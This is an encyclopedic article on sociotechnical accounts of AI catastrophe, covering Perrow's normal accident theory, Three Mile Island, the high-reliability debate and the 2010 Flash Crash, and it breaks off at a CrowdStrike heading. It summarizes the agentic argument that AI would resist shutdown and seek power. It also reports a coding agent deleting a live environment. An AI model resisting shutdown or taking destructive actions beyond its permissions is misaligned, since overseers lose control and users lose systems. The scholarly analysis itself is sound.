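# Sociotechnical accounts of AI catastrophe without autonomous agents

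## What it means to explain a catastrophe without an autonomous agent

Sociotechnical accounts of AI catastrophe explain how artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to harm on a very large scale without any machine having goals of its own. Proponents look for the cause in tightly connected systems, in organizations that grow used to warning signs, and in institutions that hand their decisions to automated processes. The better-known agentic account attributes catastrophe to an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Writers on each side often treat the other account as a distraction. Part of their disagreement is about words, since this literature uses "system", "misaligned" and "catastrophe" in more than one sense.

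### Sociotechnical systems

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organizations, rules, incentives and machines that together produce an outcome. *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, 2004) uses air travel as an example. The tyre on an airplane's landing gear works without an operator, the airplane needs a pilot, and civil aviation needs airplanes and pilots as well as laws, companies and the coordinated actions of many people. The paper draws the boundary of such a system around everything that its function requires and that somebody could design. By that rule, a legal limit on pilots' working hours is as much a part of civil aviation as a runway is.

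The term "sociotechnical" comes from research at a British coal mine, which Chen and Metcalf (2026) describe in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. After the Second World War, the mine's owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent among the miners cancelled the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they cut. The new machines needed many workers at once, which broke up the teams. The researchers concluded that restoring productivity required treating the machinery and the work teams as one unit. Chen and Metcalf add that this approach complements technical analysis, such as checking whether code runs, rather than replacing it.

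Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, based on safety science, the study of accidents across industries. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they stress that an accident can happen while every component meets its specification, because the harm comes from the way the components interact. (AUC is a common score for a model's performance.) If so, testing a model in isolation can miss the danger, however good the test is. They therefore use "AI system" for the whole deployed arrangement, including the model, the data pipeline, the review procedure, the purchasing decision and the incentives of the staff. In the literature on agentic AI, the phrase usually means the software alone.

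### The agentic account

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version of the agentic account, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic, meaning roughly that they plan and act in pursuit of objectives. There will be strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

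The argument depends largely on two theses that Bostrom (2012) named and put into much-cited wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one beach. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not establish how easily engineers could give a machine any particular goal.

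In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The clearest example is staying in operation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even if it places no value on its own survival. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligent machine has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it might kill people because they could switch it off and because their bodies contain usable matter.

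Thorstad objects that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it regardless of the consequences. He points out that money would serve many of his own aims, but he still would not rob a bank, because he has other aims as well. The agentic argument requires AI agents that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that none of the leading arguments establishes this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less dismissive. He concludes from a formal analysis that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction, since without knowing an agent's goals one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. He adds that the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of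 near-absolute power. Much of the appeal of a sociotechnical account is that it does not depend on how this dispute ends.

The argument also relies on the term "misalignment", which means a mismatch between what a system pursues or rewards and what people want. Thorstad collects narrower definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives. Misalignment comes in degrees on any of these definitions. In Thorstad's example, a machine that valued green-tea drinking very slightly too much would be misaligned but no cause for concern. Institutions can also be misaligned, as when a company wants safety but rewards its staff for speed.

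### Three meanings of "without autonomous agents"

Explaining a disaster without autonomous agents can mean that AI plays no part in it, that AI is involved only as a component, or that AI systems act on their own but their goals do not explain the harm. Evidence for one kind of explanation may not support the others.

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide after a system failure that apparently did not involve AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), ageing telecommunications equipment became unstable under about a thousand connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites that investigators were examining. The FAA's administrator reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though the findings were preliminary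 and investigators had not yet established the root cause. Events like this can show how complex systems fail, but it takes further argument to show that AI makes such failures more frequent or more severe.

Kroll and colleagues' example of AI as a component is a machine-learning model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure introduced it. Although the model made no plans and took no actions of its own, it was misaligned in the broad sense because it tracked cost when people wanted it to track need. Misalignment therefore does not require an agent, and a person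 who rejects the agentic account can still use the concept.

Cases in which AI systems do act on their own are harder to classify. In December 2025, a service within Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was down for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, attributes the outage to Kiro, a coding agent that takes actions on a user's behalf. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro make certain changes, and it then deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence and blamed user error. According to The Decoder, a senior employee said there had been at least two such outages. Fortune (2026) describes internal documents from a later review that initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted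 the reference before the review meeting.

The facts are in dispute and the damage was modest, but neither the anonymous employees nor the company said that Kiro had an aim opposed to that of its users. An explanation of the incident must cover why a program had permission to delete a live environment and why no safeguard stopped it. Amazon's defence in the later review, that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have, is already a sociotechnical explanation.

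One way to separate such a case from an agentic one is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent had exactly the objectives its users wanted. If Kiro misjudged the consequences of deleting the environment, better objectives would not have prevented the harm. If its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly regardless of what else broke, its objectives are part of the explanation, and the behaviour was misaligned on Carlsmith's definition. The press reports do not establish which of these happened. The question is even harder to answer with many agents, because the harm may come from their interaction. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "systemic risk" only for unintended behaviour that affects the wider systems around a group of agents, as opposed to a malfunction within the group.

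A few years ago there was little need to distinguish agents that act from agents whose goals explain the harm, because few AI systems outside the laboratory acted on anything. Companies now widely let agents carry out work and change live systems, so the distinction affects how people should count incidents. Anyone who treats every accident involving an agent as support for the agentic account will count too many. But autonomy can contribute to an accident even when no agent schemed, because a program that can act without approval at each step leaves people fewer chances to catch an error.

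Some events fit none of the three descriptions neatly. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 banks and the US National Security Agency attributed outages to rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) likewise describes technical staff scrambling to repair the flaws and some of the repairs causing failures. According to these reports, the AI did what people wanted and did not itself fail, but it changed the pace at which organizations had to work.

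### Accidents, global catastrophes and existential catastrophes

An accident is an unwanted loss, usually confined to one system or place. A global catastrophe does severe damage across much of the world but leaves survivors able to recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The outages above were small accidents by the standards of industrial history.

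In the preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain why an argument for one of these outcomes does not carry over to the next. To argue that an accident would become a global catastrophe (they say "civilization-scale catastrophe"), one has to show that the failure would spread and that attempts to stop it would fail. To argue that the result would be an existential catastrophe, one also has to show that survival or recovery would fail. Survival and recovery may be possible because people live far apart, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. Even a collapse that lasts for generations may be recoverable, so evidence of very long disruption is not evidence of permanence.

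Their argument has a simple form in probabilities. Let C be a global catastrophe and E an existential one, where C for this purpose covers any civilization-scale disaster, whether or not recovery follows. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome given that C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a global catastrophe, P(C), is 10 percent and that humanity would avoid an existential outcome in 95 percent of such catastrophes. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. The result depends on both P(C) and Q, and showing that P(C) is high does not establish Q.

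Sociotechnical accounts have more to explain about the value of Q than the agentic account does. A hostile superintelligent agent, if one existed, would have a reason to prevent recovery, because people who regained their strength could interfere with its plans. A failed telephone network does not resist repair, so an account that derives existential catastrophe from institutional failure needs some other reason why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh proposes that many smaller harms could wear down society's resilience until a shock causes irreversible collapse. The second term of the equation allows for a different route that involves no global catastrophe. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one such route, called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

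### The parties to the dispute

Sociologists of disaster developed most of the concepts in studies of older technologies. Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are a normal product of complex, tightly coupled systems. Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept warning signs before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Critics who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, have taken up this work, and many of them refuse to engage with existential risk. Kroll and colleagues reject the very question of risk "from AI", especially where talk of hypothetical inventions draws attention away from systems already in use. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak about existential risk, has likewise distanced himself from such critics. In an interview that Kasirzadeh cites, he said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit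 Gebru, a prominent critic of present harms, and that hers were not existentially serious. But one can hold a sociotechnical outlook without accepting Kroll and colleagues' position. Chen and Metcalf, who share much of the outlook, include catastrophic injury to humanity among the harms that regulators should examine sociotechnically.

Some researchers who take existential risk seriously, including Kulveit and colleagues, have shifted their focus from rogue AI to institutions. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the harms the critics document could themselves accumulate into an existential catastrophe.

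## Normal accidents: why complex, tightly coupled systems fail

Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. He developed the argument from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. If he is right, a disaster can happen without bad intentions, unusual carelessness, or a machine with goals of its own. Writers on AI have borrowed the idea, sometimes in a looser form.

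### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow classifies accidents by how their failures combine. In a component failure accident, a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, and the damage spreads along a path that engineers already understand. In a system accident, which he also calls a normal accident, two or more failures interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and that procedures and training did not cover. The individual failures may be small, but together they get past the safeguards and leave the operators unable to work out what is happening.

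In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow explains that such an accident is "normal" for a system because the system cannot escape the possibility, even if it rarely happens. Component failure accidents are far more common, and they are preventable. He puts the 1980s disasters involving the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical plant, the Chernobyl reactor and the *Exxon Valdez* oil tanker in that category. In each case, he writes, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

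*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's theory less strictly than he did, saying that Chernobyl unfolded very much as he had outlined. By Perrow's own account it did not, so a disaster in a complicated industry is not by itself evidence for his theory.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow holds that two properties together make a system prone to normal accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect one another in ways designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more interactively complex than an assembly line, because a fault in one stage can upset another that seems unrelated. Parts that stand close together or share a supply create similar links, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly make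 the links harder to see. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is an example, because when one station stops, the later stations predictably run out of work.

In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another in a fixed order, with little slack and little room for delay or substitution. There is one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those designed in. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order, or improvise substitutes. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on the book for people who work on patient safety, suggests that many health care organizations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

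Perrow plotted dozens of activities on a chart with these two properties as its axes. One example from each quarter of the chart appears below.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly-line production | University |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failure in one part from the rest, but engineers can easily understand what went wrong. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it can replace an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. In a nuclear plant, people may face a combination of failures that nobody expected and have no time to make sense of it. Perrow also classes aircraft, chemical plants and space missions as both complex and tightly coupled.

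A system's position on the chart can also change. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes gave controllers more room to correct mistakes. Perrow thinks that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become more linear, more loosely coupled, or both.

### Why neither form of control suits both properties

Tight coupling requires centralized control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity requires the opposite, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of several small failures interacting. A dam can therefore have a strict chain of command, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments.

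A nuclear plant needs both centralized and decentralized control, and Perrow doubts that any organization can provide both at once. Operators who must wait for orders cannot follow up an odd reading, but if every operator may act on such readings, nobody can guarantee a fast and coordinated response. He found that risky systems usually leaned towards centralization because designers and managers prefer it, although he grants that immediate central responses had their advantages. Better management would not remove the conflict, so he recommends changing the technology by making the most dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled, shrinking them, or abandoning them.

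### Three Mile Island

In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure of the water that cools the core.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The cause was probably water leaking into the air lines that worked some of the plant's valves, which had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically. With less heat leaving the reactor, its cooling water expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. The radioactive material in the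 core still gave off about 6 percent as much heat as before, so it needed constant cooling.

The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The same valve had failed earlier, and the plant's owner had then installed a light in the control room that showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Water escaped through the valve for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than a third of the cooling water was lost in the first 100 minutes.

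Meanwhile, backup pumps had started, but two closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the warning lights for these valves, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They discovered the problem after eight minutes. The delay probably did not significantly affect the damage, but the problem took up the operators' attention when they had little to spare.

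The plant's staff made their most damaging decision because of a misleading reading. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the plant had no instrument to show the water level in the core, because the vessel around the core was normally full. The staff inferred that level from the one in the pressurizer. But once the pressure dropped far enough, water in the core began turning to steam, which pushed water up into the pressurizer. The reading therefore rose while the core was losing water.

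Emergency pumps had started forcing water into the reactor about two minutes into the accident. The operators saw the high reading and cut the flow sharply. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control and can damage the plant. Later the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off.

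There were other clues, but each had an innocent explanation. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but it often was, because the valve had been leaking for weeks. A spike in pressure looked like an instrument fault, and there were real instrument faults that morning. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. At 6:22 a.m. they finally closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck. Perrow credits the idea to a newcomer to the control room. One operator testified at one time that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested it, and at another that the crew had run out of other ideas.

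By the end, more than half of the core had melted, but very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray.

Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), disagrees with the many commentators who blamed the operators. He calls most of the operators' mistakes "retrospective errors", meaning decisions that became errors only once somebody knew how the accident had worked. He has good evidence that cutting the emergency flow was one of these. Before the accident, some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, feared that leaving the flow on in nearly identical circumstances would overfill the pressurizer. Afterwards the company told plants to leave it on. This proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the instructions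 moved back towards the old ones. It is hard to call the operators' choice unreasonable when experts with months to think could not settle on the right response.

### The inevitability argument

Perrow concludes from such cases that accidents of this kind are unavoidable. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
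2. In an interactively complex system, some combinations of failures have effects that nobody has foreseen.
3. Safeguards and training work reliably only against combinations that somebody has foreseen, and each new safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the damage from an unforeseen combination can spread before the operators understand it.
5. People keep running such systems in large enough numbers and for long enough.

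Therefore, one of these systems will sooner or later have a serious accident that nobody could have prevented.

The premise about unforeseen combinations needs more support than the premise that parts fail, and simple arithmetic helps provide it. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950. The number of groups of three grows faster, from 120 to 161,700. Engineers who could check every pair in the small system might be unable to check every group of three in the large one.

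Larger systems are also more likely to have several faults at the same time. Suppose each part is out of order 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 10 parts, the chance that at least two are out of order at once is about 0.4 percent. With 100 parts, it is about 26 percent. An operator at Three Mile Island testified that, among the plant's one or two thousand valves, one should expect to find one or two in the wrong position.

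These figures exaggerate the problem if most parts cannot affect one another. One hundred stations in a simple line, for example, have only 99 direct links. Complexity in Perrow's sense depends on how many of the possible interactions can happen, so the number of parts is a poor measure of it.

The premise about numbers and time explains how a tiny risk can become a likely event. Suppose that each of 400 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident, and that the plants are independent. Over 25 years they accumulate 10,000 plant-years of operation, and the chance of at least one accident is

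1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The chance at any particular plant over the same period is about 0.25 percent. Every manager could therefore be right to think an accident at their own plant very unlikely, even though an accident somewhere in the industry should be expected.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. Any constant risk makes an accident almost certain over a long enough time, but a falling risk may not. The 400 plants begin with a combined risk of about 4 percent per year. If that risk halved every year, the total chance of an accident would stay below 8 percent even if the plants ran forever. Halving every year is a generous assumption, but Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable does require that people not learn or redesign quickly enough to drive the risk towards zero. His own example of air traffic control shows that people sometimes do reduce risk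 that quickly.

### Hopkins on vague concepts and on Three Mile Island

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined to determine which accidents the theory covers. He adds that the theory covers very few accidents and offers little help with policy.

The complaint about definitions is fair. Perrow's 1981 article treats "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as two names for the same property, but his chart plots them on independent axes. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define tight coupling as close interdependence between parts and conclude that it produces interactive complexity. If they are right, the two axes are not independent, and the chart has no scale that would settle the matter. Perrow's best reply is that researchers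 can measure both properties. He cites Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who devised measures for the petrochemical industry and, he reports, found support for the theory. That is a serious answer, although the evidence comes from a single industry.

Hopkins also attacks the theory's main example. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that it was not, and that management failures explain the accident, especially failures to pass on information. Plenty of evidence supports this. In 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut the emergency flow, as later happened at Three Mile Island. They avoided damage because the plant was running at only about 9 percent of capacity and they soon found the fault. More than a year before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, urged the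 company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also described much of the later accident in a report that reached both the manufacturer and the regulator.

Perrow had discussed these warnings in 1981 and thought they stood out only in hindsight. US plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year. A manager at Babcock & Wilcox insisted that nobody had lost the engineer's memo and that it had a low priority compared with other safety work the regulator required.

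This explains why intelligent people failed to act, not that they were unable to. The interaction that caused the accident surprised the operators, but at least two engineers had foreseen it, and Perrow's definition does not specify whose foresight counts. He later wrote that in the purest kind of system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong, but he admitted that people at all levels of the company that owned the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Three Mile Island, his main example, is therefore not a pure case. It is strong evidence that people inside a complex accident can fail to recognize it, but weaker evidence that no organization could have prevented the accident.

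The President's Commission also described an accident like this one as "eventually inevitable", but because of problems that people can fix: poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, treat a culture of informal workarounds at the plant as a further cause, which they consider compatible with Perrow's account. Hopkins points out that his own explanation takes the blame off the operators just as well as Perrow's does, so sympathy for them is no reason to prefer either.

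### The high-reliability school

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organizations that did dangerous work but had good safety records. Their examples included two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams. They attributed the good records to leaders who gave safety as much weight as performance, learning from near misses, extensive backups, and a culture that combined central command with local initiative.

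That combination directly addresses Perrow's dilemma about control. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Thorough shared training is meant to lead people to respond the same way without waiting for an order, so that their local decisions fit together.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these organizations never faced the dilemma. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in such organizations have nearly full knowledge of the technology they operate, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. The sailor's authority is also narrow, since he can stop a landing but cannot order one. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, by contrast, more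 local initiative would not have helped, because different people made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices would combine.

This reply risks becoming circular, because no safety record could count against Perrow if every complex-looking system with a good record turns out to have been simple or loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues partly avoid the problem, because an observer could check for sectors and spacing without knowing the accident rate. A fair test would rate many systems for complexity and coupling before comparing their safety records. Scott Sagan instead compared both theories with a history of near misses in the US nuclear defence system, and *Accidents, Normal* reports that he found the high-reliability view inadequate.

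A good safety record is weak evidence when the accidents in question are very rare. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year has a 99.5 percent chance of going fifty years without one, so a perfect record over that period would not show that the staff had eliminated the danger. The high-reliability researchers may well have found practices that reduce ordinary accidents, but that would not refute Perrow.

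### Leveson and the alternatives to redundancy

Dulac and his co-authors, who include the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, also criticize Perrow. They accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They think he assumes that engineers can improve safety only by adding redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra protective devices.

They agree with him about redundancy itself. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Extra engines protect an airliner only against faults that don't affect all of them. In 1983, an airliner lost oil pressure in all three of its engines at once because mechanics had left the same seal off each one.

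But engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a design, loosen the connections between its parts, or install interlocks that block dangerous actions. These measures often reduce complexity, and some protect people even when nobody has foreseen the cause of an accident. A ship's designers, for example, can provide lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink. This is a good objection to the premise that safeguards work only against foreseen combinations.

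Dulac and colleagues also give an example of the kind of accident that Kroll and colleagues stress, in which no component fails. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced signals that the software registered as a landing. The software then shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as their designers intended. Perrow's theory is too narrow in this respect, because his definition starts from failures that interact and so leaves out cases like this one.

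Perrow also recommends decoupling, so the charge that he thinks only of redundancy is not quite fair. He remarks, for example, that there is no engineering reason to keep pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants. His real disagreement with Dulac and colleagues is about efficiency. They believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while he expects a thorough redesign to be inefficient and sees competition pushing owners towards systems that run hotter, faster and bigger. The loss of efficiency probably varies between industries. If Dulac and colleagues are right about a given industry, its accidents are inevitable only while its owners keep the existing design.

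### What the theory predicts

Perrow's theory predicts more system accidents as long as people keep running many complex, tightly coupled systems and the risk does not fall quickly enough. In 1981, Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in US nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about 16 more within five years. His assumed rate was one for every 25 plant-years, so his count must have included many minor events.

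The theory does not predict when an accident will happen. Perrow wrote in 1981 that because such accidents are rare, it might be another five or ten years before one showed what the public would tolerate. More than four decades later, the NRC still calls Three Mile Island the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, and credits the reforms that followed with reducing the risk. The NRC is not a neutral judge of its own reforms, but the record is consistent with a falling risk.

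The theory also does not predict how large an accident will be, because that depends on conditions it does not cover, such as the wind and the day of the week. Perrow stresses how many conditions have to coincide before an accident becomes a catastrophe. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but in each case some other condition was missing, such as the right wind or a large population nearby. The chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

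The gap is even wider for a catastrophe that spans many systems. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause a worldwide chain of failures. Extensive repairs prevented most of the trouble, and the many failures that still occurred, in cash machines, power plants, traffic lights and elsewhere, stayed isolated from one another. *Accidents, Normal* concludes that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that the theory suits single systems such as a plant or an aircraft. Anyone who argues from normal accidents to a global catastrophe must therefore also show that the connections between systems are tight enough to carry a failure from one to the next.

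## Automated and AI systems as sources of normal accidents

Whether automated systems meet Perrow's two conditions depends on how people connect them. A program that recommends films is loosely coupled, because a bad recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it, but a program that trades shares can set off other people's programs before anyone notices. The best-documented test comes from financial markets, where firms connected thousands of fast programs long before anyone did the same with language models.

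### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. Much of the trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

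At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it completed the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

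The volume rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell 900. If fast traders bought those contracts and resold them to one another, volume might rise to 20,000. The target would then rise to 1,800, even though no new investor wanted to hold any contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and seldom hold much for long, built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the fund's program sold faster because volume was rising. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

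From 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, passing them back and forth and adding only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

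Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' systems had paused themselves after the sudden drop, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether to carry on. Some firms withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder offers. Market makers (firms that quote prices to both buyers and sellers) post these offers far from the real price to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 in all.

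### Why no program needed a goal of its own

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed the blame placed on the fund. It said the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while its orders were running. But volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb, as the 27,000 contracts traded in 14 seconds show.

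*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, offers a better measure, using records of every account's trades. It found that over four days including the crash, the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund was selling more than twelve times as many. It also found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, so their programs apparently behaved as usual.

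This sequence can be explained by programs following their instructions, without any further goals. The fund's program sold a set share of volume, the high-frequency programs kept their holdings small, and the arbitrage programs exploited price differences. One could call the fund's program misaligned in the broad sense, because it tracked volume while its owner presumably also cared about price. But it did not resist correction or conceal anything, and the fund had previously used programs that took price into account.

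### How sensible safeguards made the crash worse

*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) argues that automated markets meet both of Perrow's conditions. It draws partly on 189 interviews with people in the industry. It finds interactive complexity in the 13 exchanges and more than 40 other venues where US shares trade, and in the more than 15,000 traders who used different strategies to trade the E-Mini during the crash. It finds tight coupling in programs that watch the list of outstanding orders and can react within millionths of a second.

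Min and Borch's most valuable point is that a safeguard removed buyers from the market just as they were needed. Firms check for errors by comparing the New York Stock Exchange's public data with the faster data it sells directly to them. During the crash, the public data on several stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while the direct data ran only about 0.008 seconds late. When the two differed, many systems automatically stopped trading. The SEC and CFTC staffs did not think these pauses played a dominant role, but Min and Borch cite later researchers who think the delays were critical.

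Stop-loss orders had a similar effect. These orders automatically sell a holding when its price falls to a chosen level, which is sensible for one investor. But each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger someone else's order. Perrow warned that a new safeguard can add new interactions, and here safeguards in different firms interacted. Good management inside each firm would not have solved this, so the high-reliability school's advice is incomplete for markets.

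The Flash Crash fits Perrow's strict definition poorly, because hardly anything failed apart from the late data. It looks more like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where working parts interacted badly. Min and Borch also overstate the damage when they write of local failures bringing down the entire financial system. About $1 trillion in market value vanished for a few minutes, but the main indices closed only about 3 percent down. Studies they cite estimate that about fourteen smaller flash crashes occur every trading day. If so, such crashes are routine, and markets recover from nearly all of them.

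### The CrowdStrike outage

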